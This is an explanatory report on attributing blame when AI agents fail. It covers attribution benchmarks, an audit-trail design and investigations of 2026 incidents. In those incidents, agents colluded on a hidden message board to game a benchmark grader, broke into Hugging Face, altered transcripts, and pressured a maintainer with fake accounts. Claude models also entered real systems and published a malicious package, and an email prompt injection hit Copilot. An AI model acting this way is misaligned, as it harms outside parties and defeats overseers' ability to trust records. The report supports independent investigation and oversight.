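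Xu and Gao then trained language models on the labels from those runs, and the models scored almost 100%. When they added some plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9. A company that chose its forensic tool by the highest score could therefore end up with one that had learned to find the end of the text instead of the error.

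Xu and Gao found a similar problem in a collection that mixes injected and natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a program that looked only at the words in the current step each scored 50.3%. The program scored higher than GPT-4.1 on injected errors (65.7% to 48.1%) but much lower on natural ones (20.0% to 54.5%), and the scores on natural failures are the relevant ones for a real inquiry. Xu and Gao did not test RecordRoute, so nobody knows how much of its 91% comes from cues in the wording.

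### Experts disagree about the decisive step

All these scores are based on the assumption that each failure has a correct answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to review 289 logs independently and mark every step that helped cause a failure. In up to about 60% of cases, the experts disagreed about which step caused the failure.

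Many of these disagreements are about what the agents should have done. In one example, an analyst expects the team to search the web first and counts its decision to write code as the failure. Another analyst thinks starting with code was fine and blames a later step. This is again the problem of choosing an alternative, and a more detailed log would not solve it.

In and colleagues argue that most tests understate how well language models can find the step that caused a failure, because the tests accept only one answer. When they asked models to analyse the same failure several times, the answers covered many of the steps that experts had marked. The argument is fair, but a test that accepts more answers is also easier to pass. A list of plausible steps, with a reason for each, would give a safety team a useful start. In court, however, each vendor could hire an expert who sincerely believed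 that a step taken by someone else's agent caused the failure.

### Audita: an audit trail built for disputes

Du and Chen designed Audita for cases in which the vendor, the operator and the insurer have reasons to blame one another. It combines a hard-to-falsify record with a calculation of responsibility.

In Audita, each agent signs every message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states its intended effect. At regular intervals, Audita seals the messages with a cryptographic fingerprint, and every interested party holds a copy. Any party can then check who wrote a message, when it entered the sequence, and whether any messages are missing.

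After an incident, the operator defines the bad outcome, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. Audita works back through the messages and discards any command that did not affect the outcome, for example because its target machine was locked. It grades the remaining commands with a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure. A required message that nobody sent can also count as a cause, so Audita can identify a supervisor that failed to order a halt.

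Audita then reruns the incident without each supposed cause, and certifies a cause only if removing it lowers the risk of the outcome by at least a set amount. Finally, it compares what each party did with a list of duties that the operator registered beforehand. The verdict lists duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can show that an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or helped cause the harm while following every rule.

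These guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- **Exact reruns:** investigators can run the same models again under identical conditions. If a company rents its model from a provider that does not guarantee this, a rerun gives only statistical evidence.
- **No hidden channels:** agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, about 16% of the responsibility became invisible, though Audita did not shift it onto anyone else.
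- **Safe keys:** nobody steals the keys that agents use to sign messages. The owner of a key may still be malicious.

In all 600 simulated attempts, a malicious agent with a valid key made an innocent agent a real cause of the harm. Audita never classified the innocent agent as culpable, because that agent had broken no duty. This is a good reason to assess causation and fault separately.

Du and Chen also tested Audita on a team of agents that solved school maths problems. Several agents each worked out an answer, and another combined the answers under set rules. In at least 95% of the failures, the causes included both a solver that made a mistake and the agent that should have kept that mistake out of the final answer. Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that named a single culprit. This comparison favours Audita, because the "correct"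 answers use the same graded measure of responsibility that Audita calculates, and a method that names one culprit cannot match them.

A test on 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault is more persuasive. Audita blamed no one, but the language models tested named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. An organisation that asks a language model who was responsible should therefore expect a name even when no one was at fault.

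Audita has little advantage when investigators have only an old log. On Who&When, whose runs nobody can repeat exactly, a reduced version found the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while ordinary language-model methods scored between 41% and 51%. Du and Chen have not yet tried Audita on physical robots or in a working business. Each additional possible cause doubles the time the exact calculation takes. Eight causes take about a second, so about 27 would take a week. That may be enough for a small team of agents, but not for an incident with hundreds of relevant messages.

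### Who authorised the agent?

Principal attribution, or identifying whom an agent acted for, depends more on administration than on analysis. Reid and colleagues describe three ways it can fail inside one organisation, all of which can be fixed with existing technology. Several people's agents may share an account, so the log cannot show whose agent acted. One agent may serve many people, with no record of who requested each task. Or the agent may have its own identity, which nobody has linked to an owner.

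One recommendation is to give every running copy of an agent a lasting identifier and a named owner. An identifier for the model alone is too coarse, because a hundred copies of the same model may be running, each on a different task. Agents should also have their own permissions, because if an agent uses an engineer's login, its actions will look like the engineer's.

An identifier shows which agent acted, but investigators also need delegation records, which show who passed on a task and with what permissions. Suppose an agent that isn't allowed to delete files asks one that is allowed to delete them for it. The second agent often assumes the request is approved and carries it out. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. The deletion looks legitimate in an event log because the second agent had permission, but the delegation record would show that nobody entitled to order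 the deletion had done so. To prevent such cases, Reid and colleagues propose giving each agent narrower permissions than the one that delegated to it and rechecking its authority before every sensitive action.

Event logs fill in the rest of the history and should include each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results, and the context it worked from. Solozobov points out that logs usually record effects, such as a change to a database, but not why anyone considered the action authorised. If a manager gave an agent permission six months ago to delete data because a deadline was approaching, the reason is probably recorded only in an email, if at all.

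An organisation that controls every agent can require all these records. This is harder when its agents deal with a supplier's, because the two companies would have to agree on what to record and share. On the open internet, the other agent may have no registered owner, and investigators may be unable to trace the failure any further.

### Why a complete trace still does not name who should answer

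A complete log can still omit the most important fact because, as Solozobov notes, it records the information a system received, but not the information it should have received. A perfect log from Maven might show only that the software received an entry listing the Minab school as a naval facility. It would not contain the analyst's 2019 note, because the note never reached the target database.

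Investigators also can't determine from a trace what each party's job was. When Du and Chen changed only the registered duties in their simulated incidents, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. In the warehouse log, the checker is at fault only if its duties included checking the image's date. Someone has to choose those duties, and if the company that built the system chooses them, it can define them so that it isn't found at fault. Du and Chen accept this limit and offer Audita's results as evidence for people and courts to weigh.

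The trace may not show the people who set up the agents. Somebody decided that three agents were enough, that sharp images were better than recent ones, and that one analyst could review the results. None of those decisions is a step in the trace, although each may have mattered more than anything the planner did.

Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide in advance who will answer for a system, such as its owner or the person who approves its use, so that accountability does not depend on identifying one decisive agent after a failure. Thompson gave much the same advice about public officials long before AI agents existed. If the air force had named an owner for its image system, that officer would have to explain the seven-week-old photograph even if the experts never agreed which agent made the decisive error.

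## What have investigations of real agent incidents found, and how far can they be trusted?

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to reconstruct real failures by AI agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Agents under test at the UK government's AI Security Institute targeted real people. The investigators had a long record of what the software did, which the public still lacks for Minab. But each organisation whose test had gone wrong held the records and decided who could see them.

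| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | Three outside researchers, and OpenAI itself | Anthropic | The institute, and Anthropic |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | Transcripts and experiments on the models | 122 test runs and later replays |
| Could they rerun the main model? | The outside researchers could not | Yes | Yes |
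| Main finding | Agents worked together to cheat on a test | Models explained away signs that they should stop | Telling the model its target was a real person did not deter it |
| Main weakness | OpenAI limited the questions | The company judged its own models | The institute judged its own test |

### How 700 agents came to attack one company

For six days, OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that began with an attempt to cheat.

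On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 joined the resulting message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers studied only agents that had found the board, so these figures do not show how readily a typical agent would join an attack.

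The agents divided up the work. One set up the board on 8 July to ask for help, and the next morning it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became the main coordinator of projects to fool the benchmark's grader, and while active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents handed parts of their assignments to others, or recruited agents whose budgets were nearly spent to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks. The agents also developed rules for sharing resources that let one agent "own" a job and tell the rest to wait.

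Different agents led the attack itself. The board's founder had suggested looking for Hugging Face logins. Another agent found some exposed on the internet on 10 July and discovered a way in early the next morning. That afternoon a third gained deeper access and began directing others. An investigator who had to name one decisive agent could argue for any of the three. Most participants were not simply following orders. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, only 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason.

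Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected a grader to check how they got their answers, so they hoped to learn how the grader worked from private data at Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running that check, and the agents could have got full marks with the answers they already had.

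Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader rather than steal solutions, but the evidence is fairly weak. An AI model labelled the reasons the 100 agents gave, and found that 97 wanted information about the grader and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. When required to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

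Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that dropped a plan to email a real researcher after a fellow agent objected. But a scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues measured in teams of nine. Training may also explain it, since an OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases. The inquiry's terms did not include determining which explanation was right.

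### Each visit changed the findings

OpenAI had planned a two-day investigation. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received the full set of board messages only late on the last day. By their second visit, in early August, they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. In mid-August OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a nearly complete set.

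To test whether their records were complete, the investigators picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. This is good evidence that few of the agents involved were missing, although many transcripts had small gaps.

The extra visits corrected serious errors. At first the researchers thought the main coordinator's name referred to a phase of a project. They learned only on the last visit that agents had altered some of the transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but they would have missed the tampering if they had stopped after the planned two days.

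Even with more time, people could not have read everything, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying to them, but they can't rule it out. They found that it made errors they missed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Their timeline therefore deserves more trust than their account of motives and deceit, because they could check it against the board.

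### What altered transcripts are worth

Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record did not match what had happened. Their written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the grader and rarely thought about human investigators, but the false entries can mislead investigators too.

The 7% is a minimum and represents at least 96 transcripts. Every alteration the researchers found was a small, obvious test, but their search would have been most likely to miss subtle alterations. A transcript from this incident therefore can't prove on its own that an agent did what the record shows.

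The message board was a separate record, so it provided a partial check. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages, but the researchers found no sign that any had succeeded. Hugging Face's server logs could have provided a stronger check, but the inquiry did not examine how far the intrusion went. Signed messages like Audita's would help only in part, because a signature shows who wrote an entry, not whether it is true.

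### What OpenAI's terms left out

The inquiry covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added one about whether the benchmark had contributed to their behaviour. That was a fair question, given the impossible tasks, but it also directed attention to a test that other people had designed. The terms excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and how good the company's own investigation was. They also excluded events after 13 July, although agents continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after that date. The report is therefore of limited use in deciding whether OpenAI was careless, which matters in California's lawsuit over the attack.

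OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 word-for-word quotations in the public version. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the attackers. The researchers say that, apart from the removals they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They could not run the unreleased model, so they could not test what would have changed its behaviour.

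The researchers took no payment, but they depend on companies' goodwill. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit worrying that their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this worry "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is a reason to trust their factual claims, since researchers trying to flatter OpenAI would probably have left it out, but also to suspect that the report's tone is gentler than it would otherwise have been. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. That is fair for the access to data, but much less so for letting the company under investigation decide what investigators may ask.

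### Anthropic changed its account

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

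Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it in less than an hour. The model then used a login that one of them had leaked to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third party's systems after its own target shut down, and stopped when it recognised a real company.

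At the time, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). Claude had written that the systems it found were part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that Claude believed this.

In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement and now found two forms of misalignment. The first was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The second was "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

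Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but also missed an incident, because the AI agent that ran it overlooked some tests with internet access. Anthropic found those tests in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing for an outside inquiry had therefore improved Anthropic's own investigation before METR reported anything.

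Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. However, Claude was checking the conduct of other Claude models, and outsiders cannot repeat the search.

Outside evidence can confirm a small part of Anthropic's account. Hakan (2026), in the journalist's newsletter *Edition 14*, reports that an outside researcher had independently identified the malicious package. This shows that the package was real, but not why the model published it.

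### Replaying a run with different evidence

Unlike the researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic could rerun the models. Its staff cut a transcript off just before an important action, changed something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. Comparing how often the model took the action with and without the change shows whether it affected the model's behaviour. This is an experimental version of the counterfactual test that Zhang and colleagues use to define a decisive error.

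| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but still went ahead in about 45% |
| Mythos 5, at similar points | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never used the original route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated one |
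| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23% of replays, mostly by only reading data |
| Research model, after seeing a real company's name | Nothing | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |

The results suggest that different models need different remedies. Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, and its behavior depended on whether anyone had told it that the attack was not allowed. A clear list of permitted targets might have prevented that incident. Instructions had a less lasting effect on Mythos 5. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier.

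The last row of the table weakens the most hopeful part of the July account, in which Anthropic noted that its newest model stopped by itself and suggested that more advanced models might behave better. The replays show that the model might easily have continued. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have about a 90% chance of stopping within 400 actions. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch would also keep it going in the next, it might never have stopped.

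Replays measure what a model does, so investigators don't have to rely on its own account. But the model starts with a record full of its own earlier misconduct, and may continue partly because that record makes continuing look normal. In longer replays, another Claude model made up the responses of outside systems, and the real systems might have responded differently. A replay can show which evidence would have changed the model's behaviour, but not what the model "knew" during the original run.

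### Can a model explain its own conduct?

Anthropic also paused transcripts and asked the models questions. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems, but this fell to about 15% some 200 actions later. Overall, it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

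The model's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether it had permission to enter the real company's system, Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always admitted that it had none. The second question is a leading one, so the answer, though correct, doesn't show that the model had considered permission before anyone asked.

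In a better test of bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response that the original had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something earlier in the run had changed how the original interpreted it.

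Finally, Anthropic examined the models' internal activity with two tools, one that produces a written description of the activity at a given point and one that measures how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a particular word. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description suggested that they were real. This might indicate an unspoken doubt, but the tool's descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Some descriptions also had the model "building a justification", but it was writing an argument at the time, so they may simply have described the text.

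Anthropic says it still trusts models' written reasoning and their answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a strange conclusion, since its mistake in July came from taking such reasoning at face value. The company's monitoring software made a similar mistake in a later test. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's explanations, and about half when it could not. Investigators would do better to establish what an agent did before reading its explanation.

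### How often would it happen again, and why?

To see how common this behaviour was, Anthropic built simulated tests with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone or planting malicious software, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

Anthropic presents this as an improvement, which is true relative to Mythos 5, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, older models from the same families of incidents, scored only 21% and 22%. The figures also overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the testing software was designed to provoke misconduct. In every case where the newer models caused harm, their output had correctly described their surroundings as simulated.

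The write-up also contains an inconsistency. According to the text, Mythos 5 did worse than every other released model in all the replications, but the chart shows that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its test environment more often (70% of runs, compared with 59%). This doesn't affect the main findings, but an outside reviewer might have caught it.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It found milder biased reasoning in 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, but the rate did not rise during training, so training did not seem to reward it directly. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of the released models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged cheating attacked in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that models that learn to cheat in training may go on to attack outsiders, but it does not show that OpenAI's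 model learned this way. The information OpenAI withheld about that model's training might have helped settle the question.

### The UK institute's replays

The UK institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's finding that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model told the maintainer, "I don’t think your warning is fair."

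The maintainer rejected the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no resulting harm and scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic also assessed the incident later and judged the model's overreach and dishonesty severe.

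In October the institute published its replays in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The institute, a different investigator working on a different task, had found the same gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did.

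The two sets of replays disagree on whether telling Mythos 5 that a system is real restrains it. A plain statement to that effect stopped the model from following its original plan in Anthropic's replays, but the institute's equivalent did not. The wording, the task or the stage of the run could explain the difference, but a company that relied on such a warning to restrain the model would be taking a risk.

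Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but their outputs also described the situation as a test more often. A model that treats a situation as a test may behave better than it would in real work because it is being observed, or worse because it treats the harm as unreal, as seemed to happen with the newer models in Anthropic's simulations. Lower attack rates like these are encouraging, but they will be hard to interpret until researchers can build tests that models can't recognise.

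The institute was also investigating its own mistake, since it had run the challenge with internet access on and the models' cybersecurity safeguards off.

### What the inquiries say about people and firms

Anthropic's report describes one clear human decision. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff worried that these exercises made the model lazy and found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one. It now calls leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Evaluations at the time had shown only a small decline, within the range Anthropic had seen before, so the choice may have been reasonable. But it means that people could have influenced how Mythos 5 behaved.

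The January incident reflects worst on Anthropic's engineering. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into someone else's machine. Anthropic's error kept the model from quitting, so it is hard to blame the break-in mainly on the model's recklessness.

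Responsibility for the open internet connection is less clear. The security firm Irregular built the environments for all four incidents. Anthropic wrote the instructions, which falsely stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look. In July Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two firms, and said that either could have caught the problem by checking the connections or reading the logs. It promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in the spirit of a blameless postmortem, an engineering review that avoids blaming individuals. Anthropic thereby committed to repairing the system without admitting fault. In September it described the immediate cause as an error in a third party's environment. Anthropic did not say in either account which firm had agreed to close the connection, which a court would want to know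 first. Irregular has been conducting its own investigation.

The dates in the OpenAI report raise a similar question. By 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system and were using it to exchange messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, replaced the affected system, and approved a restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. Wijk and colleagues do not say who approved the restart or what that person knew about the earlier messages, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of their investigation.

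None of the inquiries publicly names an individual who made a decisive mistake. That is normal for an investigation meant to explain how agents behaved, and it may have made staff more willing to talk. Without names, a forum can use the reports to work out which people to look for, such as whoever approved the restart, but it would still need to question them.

### METR's missing findings on Anthropic

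In September Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic staff could share confidential information with it. By early December there was no public sign of METR's findings, so Anthropic's own account is still the main one.

METR's other work on Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.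 METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence was missing. Readers of that assessment have to trust METR about much of the evidence, and the same could happen with the four incidents.

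## Who should investigate, and what must be reported?

METR could look inside Anthropic only with Anthropic's permission, and OpenAI decided which questions outsiders could ask about the Hugging Face attack. Air accident investigators don't need an airline's permission to investigate. People who want independent inquiries into AI failures often cite aviation as a model, though some of its rules suit AI agents much better than others.

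### How aviation investigates a crash

Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating air crashes. The country where the crash happened normally leads the inquiry, and its investigators must have free access to the wreckage and flight recorders. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured can each send a representative to take part. A country that lost many citizens can also send an expert, who may visit the scene, see the facts the lead country releases and receive the final report, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

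Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an inquiry is to prevent accidents. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, adds that any proceedings to assign blame or liability must be separate. An inquiry that meets both conditions is called a safety investigation. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt is more likely to admit it to an investigator who isn't trying to punish her.

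The country leading a crash investigation should publish its final report within 12 months if possible. If it can't, ICAO's Annex 13 requires a public statement on each anniversary of the crash, describing progress and any safety issues. The annex does not cover military strikes, but a similar rule would require the Pentagon to publish a final report or a progress statement on the Minab strike by 28 February 2027.

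In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, so it can criticise a certification without judging its own decision. It can enter crash sites, inspect records and issue subpoenas. It also needs help from the manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft best, so it lets companies join the investigation as "parties" that supply technical staff. It excludes lawyers and insurers from this role and writes the analysis itself.

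The party system lets a manufacturer help gather evidence about its own product while preparing for lawsuits, but it excludes victims' families. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* warned in 1999 that this conflict of interest could damage inquiries into complex crashes. Federal law also keeps the board's final report out of damages suits, although families can use the staff's factual reports. The board can recommend changes but can't order them. The Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days but may refuse them.

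Annex 13 works less well when the lead government is under suspicion. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard, and Iran led the inquiry. Its final report attributed the shootdown to a misaligned radar and an operator who mistook the airliner for a threat. Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens, complained that the report did not explain why those errors happened. The inquiry was covered by the no-blame rule, but it was not independent. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, argues that investigators get to see crucial evidence both because they are independent and because they do not assign blame.

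### Why the US Air Force investigates a crash twice

After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually appoints a safety board and then a separate accident board. The safety board can promise witnesses and contractors that the Air Force will use their statements only to prevent accidents. It keeps those statements and its own analysis confidential. The accident board receives the flight data and other factual material, interviews witnesses again without that promise, and writes a report that the Air Force can release to families, courts and the public.

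The Supreme Court upheld this secrecy in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). An F-106 pilot was severely injured when he ejected after an engine failure. He sued the makers of the ejection equipment, who asked for the confidential statements that he and a parachute rigger had given to the safety board. The court let the Air Force withhold them.

The safety board gets frank answers and can warn other crews quickly. But outsiders can't check its reasoning, and the Air Force is still investigating itself. The accident board gives the public an explanation, but probably a less complete one, because witnesses have more reason to be guarded and the board can't see the confidential statements. Running both boards also costs more and makes witnesses tell their story twice.

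The military's single inquiry into the Minab strike can lead to discipline, so its witnesses had reason to be guarded. A safety board might have warned targeting staff within weeks about old database entries, while a second board prepared a report for release. Any promise of confidentiality would have to cover only the witnesses' statements, so that prosecutors could still establish the facts independently if they suspected a war crime.

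AI companies could use the same split between confidential and public inquiries. Whoever approved the restart of OpenAI's tests on 7 July would probably speak more freely if California's lawyers could not read the interview. But a confidential inquiry alone would mainly protect the company.

### What is different about AI agents?

AI agents are easier to investigate than aircraft in one respect. Investigators can't repeat a crash with the same plane, but they can rerun an exact copy of a model many times, as Anthropic did. That works only if somebody kept the copy, along with the settings, tools and surrounding software. Developers replace models often, and after an incident they have a good reason to change one quickly. They should be able to fix the live version, provided they first preserve a copy of the old one.

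Logs can also be deleted or never kept. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) noted that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. If the hospital in the alarm case had such an arrangement, the family might find that nobody could reconstruct why the agent had lengthened the delay.

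Secrecy is a reasonable objection to outside investigators. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are valuable to competitors and dangerous if misused. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Investigators can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, and the Air Force's boards already use people with security clearances. Protecting trade secrets may justify removing a passage from a public report, but not withholding it from the investigator.

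Aviation separates investigators from certifiers, but AI has too few outside experts to do so easily. METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI began the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Copies of that model took part, and two METR employees then helped to investigate. Nothing suggests that METR's overlapping roles affected their findings.

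Investigators have also relied heavily on the companies' own tools, such as the OpenAI model that read the Hugging Face transcripts. In October, an employee of METR and another of Redwood Research reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents after attacking it for three weeks. METR argues that developers should protect such tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems may cover up misbehaviour. Investigators could also have a rival company's model check the same transcripts, and compare the transcripts with records the developer does not control, such as a victim's server logs.

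### What would investigators need to see?

A root cause analysis looks for the conditions that produced a failure, not only the last act before it. Ezell and colleagues sort these conditions into three groups. System factors include training and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term does not imply a human-like mind.

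They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot's software failed to filter the email, which is a system factor, and the attacker's text in the inbox is a contextual factor. But the public evidence does not show whether the model mistook the hidden text for the user's request or recognised it as an intrusion and complied anyway. Those errors might need different fixes, and only the full logs could help tell them apart.

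| Type of information | What the incident report should include | What the company should keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs, outputs and reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System | The exact model and system version, and public documentation | Training details, a record of changes, and a way to rerun the system |
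| Tools | What each tool could do and what it gave access to | What the agent did with it, what came back, any errors, and how the agent got access |

METR published its own proposal on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and wants outsiders to lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents at the major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

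Investigators in such an inquiry would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause in training and judge whether the company's planned remedy would remove it. They would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally the developer would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour went away. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

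METR's list covers training in more detail, while Ezell and colleagues' would be more useful to a hospital or bank that only uses an agent. Surprisingly, their framework has no separate categories for organisational influences or unsafe supervision, the top two of the four levels of causes in an aviation scheme they cite. Their list of information to collect also omits staff interviews. An investigator could therefore gather everything listed and still not learn who approved a risky test. METR's demand for interviews would help to fill that gap.

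### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from 1 January 2027. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and applies to many ordinary harms that the two state laws don't cover.

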